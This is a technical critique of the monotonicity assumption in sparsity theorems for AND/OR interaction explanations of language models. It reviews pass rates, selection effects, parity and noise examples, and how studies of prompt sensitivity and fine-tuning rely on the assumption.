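A sentence stayed in the test only if the gap between its intact and fully masked scores, in log-odds, was at least the minimum rise. The interaction counts are means, with standard deviations in brackets. They include only AND interactions.

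The pass rates are far above what random steps would give. If each of the ten steps had an independent, even chance of going up, about one sentence in 1,024 would pass. However, the percentages don't reflect how far a curve falls, so a sentence whose curve dips by 0.01 fails just like one whose curve drops by 3.

Ren and colleagues also don't state how many sentences remained after exclusions, so it is unclear how many the percentages cover. They can't cover all 1,000, because 89.87% of 1,000 is 898.7 sentences. The figure for OPT-1.3B would fit 71 of 79 sentences, and the one for LLaMA-7B 71 of 84. For Aquila-7B, the smallest sample that fits is 279. Much larger samples fit too. The 95% confidence interval for OPT-1.3B would be about 81% to 95% with 79 sentences, and about 88% to 92% with nearly 1,000. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because SQuAD groups its passages by Wikipedia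 article and the first 1,000 therefore cover relatively few topics.

### Which sentences the test left out

The minimum rise removes every curve that ends below zero, which can change the pass rate a great deal. For example, if the ten words in each sentence act independently, the curves are straight lines that either rise at every step or fall at every step. If half of them rise and half fall, the pass rate is 50% before the filter removes the falling curves and 100% afterward.

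Real sentences contain interactions, so their curves bend, and some fail even after the filter. The 85–90% figure mainly shows that, in the three models, interactions seldom bend a curve with a clear overall rise enough to make it dip along the way. This finding is narrower than the claim that average output usually rises as words appear.

The filter also removes sentences with a small positive rise. The minimum rise was 1 for OPT-1.3B and 3 for Aquila-7B, which means the ten words had to multiply the odds of the target by at least 2.7 and 20, respectively. The average step per word was therefore at least 0.1 for OPT-1.3B and 0.3 for Aquila-7B, so a local fall had to overcome a steeper trend in Aquila-7B. Because the minimum differs between models, the pass rates can't be used to rank them. Ren and colleagues give no reason for the different values.

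They also dropped sentences for which the model predicted a stop word, such as "the" or "a". A stop word is often a sensible guess even where the text continues with a content word, so the remaining sentences are those whose context points to something more specific. The masked words are also content words, so revealing them probably helps most in these sentences. The rule is reasonable for explaining meaningful predictions, but it probably raises the pass rate, and the result applies only to predictions of content words.

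Because the number of excluded passages is unknown, the pass rate for ordinary text could be much lower. For example, if the two rules removed 40% of the passages and 89.87% of the rest passed, the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the excluded passages were monotone, to 94%, if all of them were.

### Monotone and non-monotone sentences compared

The sentences that failed the monotonicity check had about 1.5 times as many salient interactions as the others for OPT-1.3B, 1.6 times as many for LLaMA-7B and 2.2 times as many for Aquila-7B. Salient interactions were still sparse in these sentences, averaging 4–8% of the 1,023 possible interactions, compared with 3–5% in monotone sentences.

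This weakens the case for monotonicity as an explanation of sparsity. If a monotone curve kept the number of interactions low, sentences without one should have had hundreds of interactions. Something else must keep the number low in the non-monotone sentences, and it probably does so in the monotone ones too. Ren and colleagues write that their theory can explain the sparsity of about 84.52–89.87% of samples, but these figures are only the percentages of sentences that satisfy one of the theory's premises.

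The difference between the groups may still reflect more than chance. The evidence is strongest for Aquila-7B, where the gap is about three standard errors even with the smallest sample that fits the published percentage. The difference for OPT-1.3B could be chance, because it is only about a quarter of the standard deviation and would be less than one standard error in a sample of 79 sentences with eight failures. A standard deviation of 52 around a mean of 29 also implies that a few OPT-1.3B sentences had very high counts, although their curves were monotone.

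A small overall rise could account for both the falls and the higher counts. When a curve climbs only slightly, even a small negative effect can make it dip. A sentence with a small rise may also lack any strong interaction. The threshold for salience was relative to the sentence's largest effect, so when that effect is weak, more of the others count as salient. The 4% limit on adjusting the outputs also tends to raise the count, because it is relative to the overall rise, so the extraction removes less noise when the rise is small.

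Redundant words are another possible cause. If any one of six words is enough to suggest the target, the curve flattens towards the right, and one mildly harmful word can make the flat part fall. An OR over six words also adds 63 AND interactions to the count. Redundancy would therefore produce falls and high counts together, and an extraction that included OR interactions might show a smaller difference.

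An analyst could easily check both possibilities with the existing data by comparing monotone and non-monotone sentences with a similar overall rise, using the same absolute threshold for all of them, and counting AND and OR interactions together. If the two groups no longer differed in sparsity, monotonicity would not even be a useful sign of it.

### Do falls come from too little training?

Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to insufficient training. They argue that language models are hard to train to full convergence because sentences are so diverse, and they limit their theory to the ideal case of a well-trained network.

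If they are right, the pass rate should rise as training continues. The 2024 paper doesn't test this on successive versions of a model, and its comparison of three models doesn't support it. LLaMA-7B has about five times as many parameters as OPT-1.3B, and Meta trained it on several times as much text. Yet it had the lowest pass rate of the three, even though its minimum rise was twice that of OPT-1.3B. A comparison of three models with different filters is not conclusive, but if training clearly helped, LLaMA-7B should have had a higher pass rate than OPT-1.3B.

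A more basic problem is that a language model also learns to give accurate probabilities to words that their context makes unlikely, and real text contains such words. Suppose a text continues "coffee with milk and" with "salt". An accurate model should give "salt" a lower probability when "coffee" and "milk" are visible than when both are masked. The curve for this target should therefore fall, and more training would make it steeper. Requiring a minimum rise excludes sentences in which the context as a whole makes the target less likely, but not those in which only some of the words do.

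In their own parity experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network classified all 1,000 training samples correctly. They state that this kind of task does not satisfy the monotonicity assumption, so the assumption can fail because of the task itself.

More training doesn't always simplify a model's interactions. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, the first 1,000 or so steps mainly removed interactions that cancelled each other, and later steps added many high-order interactions that also cancelled each other. Fine-tuning differs from the original training, and the paper doesn't report average-output curves, so this is only indirect evidence.

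A direct test would run the same sentences through successive checkpoints of one model, with the target, variables and baseline fixed. The analyst should choose the sentences once, because applying the minimum rise at each checkpoint would change the sample. The analyst should also judge how well-trained the model is by a measure other than monotonicity, such as its prediction error on new text. Otherwise every failure of monotonicity could be attributed to poor training, and no result could refute the claim that well-trained models are monotone.

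### The 2026 test

Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models. Five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. The last was Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The inputs were 100 sentences on subjects such as monetary policy, public health, global trade and the collapse of cryptocurrencies, with ten hand-picked words or phrases in each serving as the variables.

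According to the paper, monotonicity and smoothness hold for the majority of samples, but neither the main text nor the figure captions give a percentage for any model. "Majority" could mean 55% or 95%, so readers can't tell from this whether newer models satisfy the assumption more often than the 2024 ones did, or whether the pass rate depends on model size. Five versions of Qwen2.5 would be well suited to testing the effect of size. For smoothness, readers would need both the percentage and the value of C used in the check, because every curve is smooth for some value of C.

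The numbers in the main text measure sparsity and fit. The average counts of salient interactions mentioned earlier, from 10.2 to 79.1, showed no clear change as models grew. These counts include OR interactions and use a different threshold from the 2024 counts, so comparing the two doesn't show whether interactions have become more or less sparse since then.

The R² of 0.997 for the 100 strongest interactions is not evidence for monotonicity either, because reversing the sign of every output turns the curve upside down but leaves R² unchanged.

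For image networks, even the link between monotonicity and sparsity is indirect. Zhang and colleagues counted interactions among the ten image blocks with the strongest activation, leaving the other 15 visible, but checked the two criteria with the 13 merged variables described earlier, which cover all 25 blocks. The curve and the interaction count for an image therefore come from different sets of masked inputs. The language models don't have this problem, because both checks used the same words and phrases.

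### How the choice of target can produce a rising curve

In the 2026 test, the target was the token that the model predicted after the intact sentence. This choice makes a rising curve more likely, even if nobody filters the sentences afterwards.

In an untrained network, for example, each word might raise or lower the score of every possible token by a random amount, independently of the other words. The curve for a randomly chosen token would be as likely to fall as to rise. But the token that scores highest on the intact sentence has the highest of tens of thousands of scores, so the ten words' effects on it very probably add up to a large positive number. Its curve would then be a rising straight line, and the untrained network would pass the monotonicity check on nearly every sentence.

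The same thing can happen when words interact, as long as similar masked inputs tend to get similar scores. The winning token has an unusually high score on the intact sentence, and that score tends to move toward a typical value as more words are masked. The average output then rises with the number of visible words, apart from random fluctuations.

In the 2024 tests, the target was the word that actually came next, so it did not depend on the model's predictions. But requiring a minimum rise in score had an effect similar to choosing the target from those predictions, because it kept only sentences that scored well above their fully masked versions.

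A control with random weights would show how much of a pass rate comes from selection. The analyst would take an untrained network with the same architecture, choose targets and exclude sentences by the same rules, and count the monotone curves. If 80% of the control's sentences passed, a rate of 87% in the trained model would be weak evidence that training makes curves monotone. Neither paper reports such a control in its main text. An easier check is to score several plausible continuations of each sentence, chosen in advance by a person, and report the pass rate for each.

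### What the published tests do not cover

Two other papers from 2026 restate the monotonicity condition but check only whether interactions are sparse. All four works in the table come from Quanshi Zhang's group. The model counts are the numbers of models checked for monotonicity or sparsity.

| Work | Language models | Inputs | Result for monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 3, up to 7 billion parameters | up to 1,000 SQuAD passages | 84.52–89.87% |
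| Zhang and colleagues | 10, up to 14 billion | 100 sentences | "majority" |
| Lou and colleagues | 11, up to 14 billion | 20 prompts per model and dataset | none |
| *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* | 4, up to 7 billion | 20 samples per model and dataset | none |

Lou and colleagues could have produced the missing results with little extra computation, because they had already run all 1,024 masked versions of every prompt and only needed to average the outputs. With 20 prompts per setting, the pass rates would be rough, but they would extend the evidence to financial text and to models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

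None of these tests includes a model with more than about 14 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues say they left out larger models and closed ones because their computing resources were limited. Closed models are also harder to access. The published tests replace word embeddings inside the model and read the probability of a chosen token, but commercial services usually accept only text and reveal few or no probabilities. An outside analyst would have to mask words with ordinary characters, such as underscores, and estimate the token's probability from repeated answers. Masking words this way changes the baseline, so a different pass rate would not necessarily reflect a difference between the models.

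Long prompts are also untested. The inputs so far are single sentences or the opening lines of a paragraph. Masking ten words in a prompt of several thousand would leave almost all of it unchanged, and the curve would describe only those ten words. Dividing the prompt into ten sections and masking whole sections would be more informative. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 1,024 runs would process about 10 million tokens, which is manageable for a modest sample. The pass rates for words don't predict the result for sections, because a section can contain a complete argument or contradict another section.

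The DeepSeek-R1 models in the 2026 test can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Zhang and colleagues scored only the next token after a sentence. Lou and colleagues also note that their target-token scores may not fully capture multi-step reasoning or long answers. To test reasoning, an analyst would first have to decide whether to keep the reasoning text fixed when masking part of the question or have the model write new reasoning for each mask. Fixed text may already contain the answer, in which case masking the question will hardly change the score. New reasoning makes the score vary between runs, so the analyst needs several runs per mask to get a stable average. Because the two procedures measure different curves, a model could pass the test with one and fail with the other.

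## How the assumption fails and how failure shows

A parity function clearly violates the monotonicity assumption. Its output is 1 when an odd number of variables is visible and 0 otherwise, so its average output runs 0, 1, 0, 1 as more variables become visible, falling at every second step. Averaging doesn't smooth out these drops, because all masked inputs with the same number of visible variables have the same output.

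With three variables, the interaction effects are:

| Order | Output at that size | Number of groups | Effect of each group | Order total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the triple has an effect of 1 − 3 + 6 = 4. An effect of order k has size 2^(k−1), because a group of k variables has 2^(k−1) subsets of odd size, and their outputs of 1 all enter the alternating sum with the same sign. With ten variables, all 1,023 effects are non-zero and the largest in size is −512, although the output never exceeds 1. At a threshold of 5% of the largest effect's size, only the 386 effects of order 6 and above would count as salient.

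Ren and colleagues list parity as a case that breaks the monotonicity assumption. Their version alternates between +1 and −1, which doubles every effect. Parity also breaks the order limit, since the largest effect belongs to the group of all variables, and the decay limit, since the curve keeps returning to 0. The example therefore can't show that the falls in the curve make the interactions so numerous.

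### A network trained on parity

Ren and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 100 neurons to tell whether ten binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Its exponent p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for language models. When one digit in ten is masked, the decay limit allows the average output to drop to 35% of its final value at p = 9.9 and to 13% at p = 19.7. At p = 1.5, the output must stay above 85%.

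The network's perfect accuracy applies only to its 1,000 random training sequences. If these were drawn independently, they would cover only about 640 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the network may have memorised answers instead of learning the rule.

It may seem odd that p exists here at all, since a curve that returns to 0 and rises again has no exponent. But the number of ones in a sequence is different from the number of visible variables. Suppose that masking a digit sets it to 0. Masking a digit that is already 0 then changes nothing. For a sequence with five ones and five zeros, a perfect parity judge (1 for odd, 0 for even) has this curve:

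0, 0.50, 0.56, 0.50, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.44, 0.50, 1

The zigzag is now much smaller, and half of the total rise comes at the last step. The smallest p is about 6.6. Only groups containing only ones have an effect, so there are 31 non-zero interactions out of 1,023. Even a parity task can therefore have a sparse explanation on some inputs, even though the curve isn't monotone.

### The other exceptions

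Ren and colleagues describe five situations in which interactions may not be sparse, and say which of their assumptions each one breaks:

| Situation | Assumption broken, according to the paper | Average-output curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the outputs | Order limit | Usually changes little |
| Parity of the number of visible variables | Monotonicity | Zigzags |
| OR over many variables | Order limit | Rises, then stays flat |
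| Periodic output, such as a sine | Order limit and monotonicity | Depends on the input values |
| Task that needs every variable, such as counting ones | Monotonicity, and p may be large | Depends on the input |

An OR over all the variables violates only the limit on interaction order, and the earlier version that leaves out one of ten patches violates none of the three assumptions.

A periodic function can be monotone and sparse on one input and neither on another. The paper's example is the sine of the sum of the visible variables. If all ten variables equal 0.1, the sum goes from 0 to 1 as variables become visible, and the sine rises throughout. Each single-variable effect is about 0.1, and every other effect is 0.001 or smaller, so the explanation has ten salient interactions. If all ten variables equal 2, the sine starts 0, 0.91, −0.76, −0.28, 0.99, and the effects tend to grow with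 order.

### Why noise grows with order

Noise does most of its damage in the interaction effects, where the curve hardly registers it. As mentioned earlier, independent errors in the outputs give an effect of order k an error variance 2^k times that of a single output, because variances add up even where the outputs are subtracted. For errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 log-odds units:

| Order | Outputs combined | Standard deviation of the effect |
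|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.60 |

A trained network normally gives the same score each time it receives the same masked input, so "noise" here means variation between masked inputs that follows no pattern. Independence is a strong assumption, because two inputs that differ by one word probably have similar errors, which largely cancel in the alternating sum. Errors that alternate in sign with the number of visible variables add up instead, and their sum grows even faster than that of independent errors.

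Suppose ten variables each add 0.1 to the output, and the output is also 0.01 higher whenever an odd number of them is visible. The curve rises throughout, in steps that alternate between 0.11 and 0.09. Yet the order-10 effect is −5.12, about five times the intact input's output in magnitude. With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, 386 interactions count as salient, but none of the ten single-variable effects do, although they account for nearly all of the output. Adjusting each output by at most 0.01 removes the alternation and leaves only ten interactions. This is a good reason to allow small corrections during extraction, though they make it harder to use the result as evidence of sparsity.

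Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over a very large number of masked inputs smooths out anomalies in the curve. With ten variables, this works best at order m = 5, where 252 masked inputs each have five visible variables. Only ten inputs have one visible variable and only ten have nine, so one strange output can move those points noticeably, and the point for the intact input is a single output with no averaging.

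High-order effects can also be strong when the curve levels off. In KataGo, a network that plays Go, the estimated advantage stops growing once one side has many more stones than the other, and *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* attributes the high-order interactions it found to this. Its proof approximates the average score by a quadratic function of the number of stones and states that the squared terms can't cancel. For three or more variables they do cancel: with averages of 0, 1, 4 and 9, the triple's effect is 9 − 3 · 4 + 3 · 1 = 0. High-order effects need a sharper bend than a quadratic has, as with averages of 0, 1, 2 and 2, which give the triple an effect of −1.

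### How extra words can lower the score

In language, a fall usually requires only words that mislead when part of their context is missing. The curve averages over all sets of visible words of a given size, not just those that follow reading order, so a correction at the end of a message may be visible while the statement it corrects is masked.

Negation tends to cause an early dip. Suppose the target is "negative" and a review contains "not good". In a made-up example, "good" alone lowers the score by 2, "not" alone raises it by 0.5, the pair has an interaction effect of 3.5, and eight other words add 0.1 each. The average score is 0, −0.07, −0.06, 0.02 and 0.19 with zero to four words visible, and 2.8 with all ten visible. The curve dips because one visible word cannot complete the pair, and only one of the 45 possible selections of two words does.

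A correction can produce a dip or a peak, depending on the target. Suppose the message is "The meeting is on Tuesday as usual. Correction: Thursday", and only these two days are possible. For the target "Tuesday", let "Tuesday" add 2, "usual" add 1 and "Thursday" subtract 2. "Correction" has no effect alone, but its three-way interaction with the two days adds −3. The curve for "Tuesday" is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0, −2, which peaks halfway. The curve for "Thursday" is 0, −0.25, −0.5, 0, 2, which dips halfway. Both curves fail the check, although these scores reflect a correct reading of the message.

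Irrelevant sentences can lower the score too. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin":

| Added sentence | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
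| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the misleading hint. These changes are measured in logits, so part of each may be a shift that all tokens share, and the log odds could change by a different amount.

The curve can rise even when some sentences are harmful. If we treat whole sentences as variables and assume that their effects add up, the helpful sentence and two irrelevant ones at −2.3 each total +0.2, so the curve is a straight line that rises slightly. Another irrelevant sentence with the same effect would make it fall at every step.

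In practice the effects probably don't just add up. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm to a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Support for "Berlin" dropped mainly because these heads passed on less from the question, while the irrelevant words contributed almost nothing against "Berlin" directly. If the question's words were also variables, this harm would appear as negative interactions between them and the irrelevant words. The curve could then rise at first and fall later, once both the question's words and the irrelevant words were likely to be visible.

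Distraction can increase as irrelevant statements are added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, added between one and fifteen irrelevant statements to synthetic arithmetic problems. On problems with five reasoning steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Newer models may resist distraction better. The experiment also kept all the necessary statements, whereas the average-output curve is computed by hiding them as often as the irrelevant ones. The benefit of restoring a necessary statement could easily outweigh the harm from a distractor.

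The errors can favor one answer. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that text unrelated to an image generally lowered the accuracy of models that take both as input, and in most settings made them answer "yes" less often. Revealing such text would tend to lower a curve for "yes" and raise one for "no".

### Chosen deletions and the average over all deletions

Removing words from a text need not weaken a model's prediction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes an unimportant word as long as the prediction stays the same. People became less accurate on the reduced texts, while the models kept their original answers. The paper attributes the models' behavior to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input.

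Input reduction removes words in one carefully selected order. Ten words can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so the score can be high along one of them even if the average is low at every input size. The paper's remedy was to train models to be less certain on reduced inputs, which would probably make average-output curves steeper.

More recent work on prompts has the same limitation. Guo, Hu and colleagues (*Less Noise, More Voice*, 2026) deleted fewer than 5% of the tokens in mathematics prompts, choosing those on which the model being trained differed most from a reference model. Accuracy on previously failed problems rose by more than 20%, but only about 20% of prompts improved. The model would also solve some failed problems by luck on a second attempt, so the deletions may not account for all of the gain. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) likewise found that pruning the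 worked examples in a prompt can improve performance.

One harmful word is rarely enough to make the average score fall. Suppose deleting one of ten words raises the score by 1, and deleting any of the other nine lowers it by 0.5. The average deletion lowers the score by (9 · 0.5 − 1)/10 = 0.35, so the curve still rises by 0.35 at its last step. *Think Clearly* (2025) likewise found that deleting selected tokens from reasoning models' stored reasoning improved accuracy, while deleting random tokens reduced it.

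Random deletion is closer to what the assumption is about, and it sometimes helps as well. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) examined questions that a model got wrong with the full image but right in every trial with randomly chosen parts of it. The model could answer about 45% of these questions from the text alone when the trials kept 196 image tokens, and 76% when they kept 16. The image was apparently misleading the model on those questions. The average-output curve for the image tokens would probably fall somewhere if the target were the correct answer, but it would probably rise if the target were the model's own wrong answer, so a test that always uses the model's prediction could miss these failures.

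### Diagnosing a failure from the shape of the curve

The shape of a curve narrows down the cause, though several causes can produce the same shape:

| Shape | Likely causes | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Dip at the first orders | Odd score on the fully masked input; words that mislead alone | Another baseline |
| Peak before the end | Evidence that counts against the target once combined; a harmful word among redundant ones | Another target, or removing a suspect word |
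| Zigzag | Too few samples; interactions among many variables | More samples |
| Flat line with a jump at the end | Every variable is needed; any masking disrupts the model | Another baseline |

When the curve dips early, the analyst should first look at the scores for inputs with a single visible word. If nearly all of them are below zero by a similar amount, the fully masked input is the likely cause, and a different baseline should remove the dip. If one or two words score far below the rest, they are probably misleading without their context. Merging "not" and "good" into one variable would confirm this for the negation example, but the merged curve is computed over different variables, so it shouldn't replace the original result.

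When a curve peaks and then falls, the curve for another target can show which answer the added words support instead. In the meeting example, the curve for "Thursday" rises exactly where the curve for "Tuesday" falls, which suggests that the correction caused the fall. If no alternative gains, the added words may just be making the model's prediction less certain.

An analyst who has already scored all 1,024 masked inputs can test the removal of a suspect word without running the model again. The word is masked in 512 of those inputs, and averaging their scores by the number of unmasked words gives the curve for the other nine. In the earlier function with a negative triple, removing any member of the triple leaves a straight rising line, while removing one of the seven irrelevant variables leaves the peak in place. If no single removal eliminates the peak, more than one group of words may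 be causing it, and the analyst can try removing pairs.

A zigzag in a sampled curve is most likely sampling error, so the analyst should add samples before looking for a cause in the model. In an exact curve, interactions of order k or lower produce a polynomial in m of degree at most k, which changes direction at most k − 1 times. Three changes of direction therefore require an interaction of order 4 or higher. The full parity zigzag over ten variables has nine changes, so it requires an interaction of order 10. The turns may still come from small irregularities in the scores. Repeating the runs with higher numerical precision or a second baseline shows whether they persist.

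A curve that stays flat and then jumps at the last step passes the weak monotonicity check but may violate the other conditions. If the average output rises from 10% to 100% of its final value at the last of ten steps, p must be about 22. If it rises from 0 to 1 at that step, no p works, and the 2026 smoothness criterion needs C = 10. Lou and colleagues explain that the decay limit excludes outputs dominated by dense interactions of very high order. However, a single interaction among all ten variables, the sparsest possible explanation, can also produce a curve that stays at 0 until the last step.

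The analyst can test whether every word is really needed by adding a word that can't matter and masking only that one. If the score collapses, the mask token is disrupting the model. If the score stays high, but masking any of the original words makes it collapse, the words probably depend on one another.

### What follows from a failed check

A failed check means that a premise of the published sparsity theorems is false for that input, so the analyst can't cite the theorems as stated. The input may still have few interactions. Parity fails the check with 1,023 non-zero effects, but the negative triple also fails it with only four. In the 2024 test, the non-monotone sentences had more salient interactions than the others, but still few.

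Universal matching holds whatever the shape of the curve, and an analyst with all 1,024 scores can still compute every AND effect by addition and subtraction. Given a threshold for salience and a rule for handling noise, the analyst can then count the salient effects to determine directly whether the interactions are sparse for that input.

A failure also does not show that the model is badly trained or that its answer is wrong, as the meeting example demonstrates. If a second baseline or target removes the fall, the analyst should report both results. Reporting only the version that passes would raise the pass rate without making the assumption more reliable.

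## Explanation methods that rely on the assumption

Every method can extract interactions without a monotone curve, because universal matching holds for any table of scores. Researchers bring in monotonicity later, when they say that theory guarantees a short list of interactions for a trained network. They usually cite the 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues for this guarantee. That proof assumes monotonicity, among other conditions.

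A study can therefore rely on the assumption without computing a curve. Four recent studies of language models do this, covering prompt sensitivity, fine-tuning, agreement between models, and legal judgments. Most of their numbers are direct counts or sums of effects, which don't depend on the sparsity proof. The proof matters for inferring, from the few interactions found in the tested prompts, that networks encode few interactions and that the ones found are therefore the patterns the model uses.

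### Extracting AND and OR interactions

All four studies use nearly the same procedure, which *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* credits to Li and Zhang (2023). For each input it works as follows:

1. Run the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and store the scores v(L), where L is the set of visible variables.
2. Split each score into two parts: v_and(L) = ½(v(L) − δ(L)) + γ(L) and v_or(L) = ½(v(L) − δ(L)) − γ(L). Both γ and δ start at arbitrary values, often zero.
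3. Compute the AND effects from the first part and the OR effects from the second.
4. Adjust γ and δ to reduce the sum of all absolute effects, and repeat step 3 until the sum stops falling.
5. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds the threshold τ.

The term γ moves output between the two parts and has no limit. δ corrects for noise. Both the fine-tuning study and Lou and colleagues limit δ to 1% of the gap between the intact and fully masked scores, compared with 4% in the 2024 sparsity tests.

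Take the earlier OR of "terrible" and "awful", with an effect of 1. With γ and δ at zero, each part gets half of the output:

| Effect | Before minimisation | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| "terrible", AND | 0.5 | 0 |
| "awful", AND | 0.5 | 0 |
| both words, AND | −0.5 | 0 |
| either word, OR | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 2 | 1 |

The minimisation moves everything into the OR part and finds the single interaction that describes the function.

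The procedure works less well for single words, where AND and OR interactions are the same because both act whenever the word is visible. If ten words each add 0.1 to the score, the starting split gives twenty effects of 0.05. Their sum is already at its minimum, so the procedure does not favor merging them. The interaction count is then twenty with a threshold of 0.04 and zero with a threshold of 0.06. Adding each single word's two effects before applying the threshold avoids this.

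### How much of the sparsity comes from the procedure

The procedure searches for a short list of effects, but some of the shortness would occur with any table of scores, including random numbers. Ten variables have 1,023 possible AND effects and 1,023 possible OR effects, which together have to match only 1,023 scores (excluding the fully masked one). This gives 1,023 linear equations, and the sum of absolute values can always be minimised with at most 1,023 non-zero effects, so at least half of the 2,046 effects can be exactly zero.

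This doesn't explain why studies usually find only 50 to 150 salient interactions in a prompt. To measure how much of the remaining reduction comes from the procedure, an analyst can shuffle the 1,024 scores among the masked inputs and extract interactions again with the same settings. The shuffled table has the same scores but no pattern. If it yields 900 salient interactions and the real table yields 80, the model's outputs have structure that the procedure did not create.

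Such a result would still not confirm monotonicity, because reversing the sign of every score turns the curve upside down but does not change the count.

### Prompt sensitivity in 50 models

Qin and colleagues presented the largest of these studies at ICML 2026. They asked how much a model's interactions change when someone reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. They tested 50 open models from six families on multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differ in details such as whether they use "Answer:" or "ANSWER::".

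For each pair of templates, they take every interaction that is salient under at least one of them and compute

|a − b| / ( (|a| + |b|)/2 )

where a and b are its normalised effects under the two templates. The average over interactions, template pairs and questions is the model's sensitivity score. An interaction that doesn't change contributes 0, and one that doubles contributes about 0.67. The maximum is 2, and any change of sign gives exactly 2, however small one of the effects is. An effect that goes from 0.11 to −0.001 therefore counts as much as a complete reversal.

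The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the most stable model scored well above the midpoint of the scale. Larger models generally scored lower. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, the score fell from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. In the OLMo-2 family, it fell from 1.739 at 1 billion parameters to 1.629 at 7 billion, then barely changed, reaching 1.623 at 32 billion. Fine-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive than their base versions, and adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the scores substantially.

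Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than comparable dense models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which activates about 3 billion parameters, scored 1.580, while the dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 1.483.

The ranking hardly depends on the threshold τ. Across 16 values from 0.05 to 0.20, the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.99. But the extraction could affect how high the scores are, because its result can depend on its starting values. Running it twice on the same template would show how high the score gets when the prompt hasn't changed.

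Qin and colleagues also found that high-order interactions were the least stable and that the four factors (fine-tuning, size, dense design and worked examples) mainly stabilised low-order ones. They call this unexpected, but part of it follows from the way noise grows with order. Low precision adds to the noise, since the models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores a logit between 16 and 32 only in steps of 1/64.

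The paper cites monotonicity without testing it. A footnote in its appendix lists the three conditions of the 2024 proof in words, including greater confidence when less of the input is masked. The data needed to test this condition were available. In the example about which animal does not lay eggs, the question and options have 13 words, so five templates require 40,960 model runs. Averaging the scores at each level of masking would have given one curve per template.

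Qin and colleagues score the correct answer even on questions that the model gets wrong, which makes failures of monotonicity likely. Suppose a model gives each of four answer letters a probability of 25% when every word is masked, but gives the correct letter only 5% when it reads the full question. The log odds drop from −1.1 to −2.9, so the curve ends about 1.8 below zero and can't be monotone. When a change of template turns a right answer into a wrong one, the same question may be monotone under one template and not under the other, and these cases matter most in a study of prompt sensitivity.

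The sensitivity score is still usable when monotonicity fails, because the effects it compares can be computed without that assumption. However, the theory no longer predicts few salient interactions under both templates. If the non-monotone version has many more of them, the score averages over a different and probably noisier set, so it helps to report the number of interactions along with the score.

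### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of prompts and good responses. The May 2026 study *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracks interactions during this training for seven combinations of model and dataset. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the datasets cover legal questions, general instructions and emotions in Reddit comments.

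At each point in training, the study sorts interactions into three groups. Preserved interactions were salient before fine-tuning and have stayed salient since, removed ones were salient before but no longer are, and the rest are new. For each group, it then computes the share of strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel, and the share that also appears, with the same sign, in a second model.

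Removed interactions scored close to zero on both measures. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength also appeared in the second model. The study therefore concludes that the interactions lost in roughly the first 1,000 steps, and most of those gained later, are noise.

The comparison with a second model favours this conclusion because the second model was fine-tuned on the same dataset. If fine-tuning removes an interaction that both models had learned, the interaction no longer appears in the second model and is counted as specific to the first. Using the second model as it was before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

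The "extremely brief" useful stage is also longer than it sounds. Each step used 64 examples and the emotion dataset has about 58,000 comments, so 1,000 steps cover at least one full pass through the data. Training ran for 30 passes, so it is not very surprising that the model overfits somewhere in the remaining 29. Someone who fine-tunes for one or two passes may never reach the harmful stage.

The study restates monotonicity but tests only sparsity. The test, in Appendix B, divides every effect by the largest one in the same model–dataset setting and plots the effects from all 20 inputs together in descending order. Most are close to zero, but pooling the inputs can make the effects look sparser than they are. If one prompt has a maximum effect of 10 and another has 100 effects of 0.3, all 100 appear near zero on the shared scale.

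Even a monotonicity test might have missed the removal of hundreds of interactions, because the curve doesn't show effects that cancel out among interactions of the same order.

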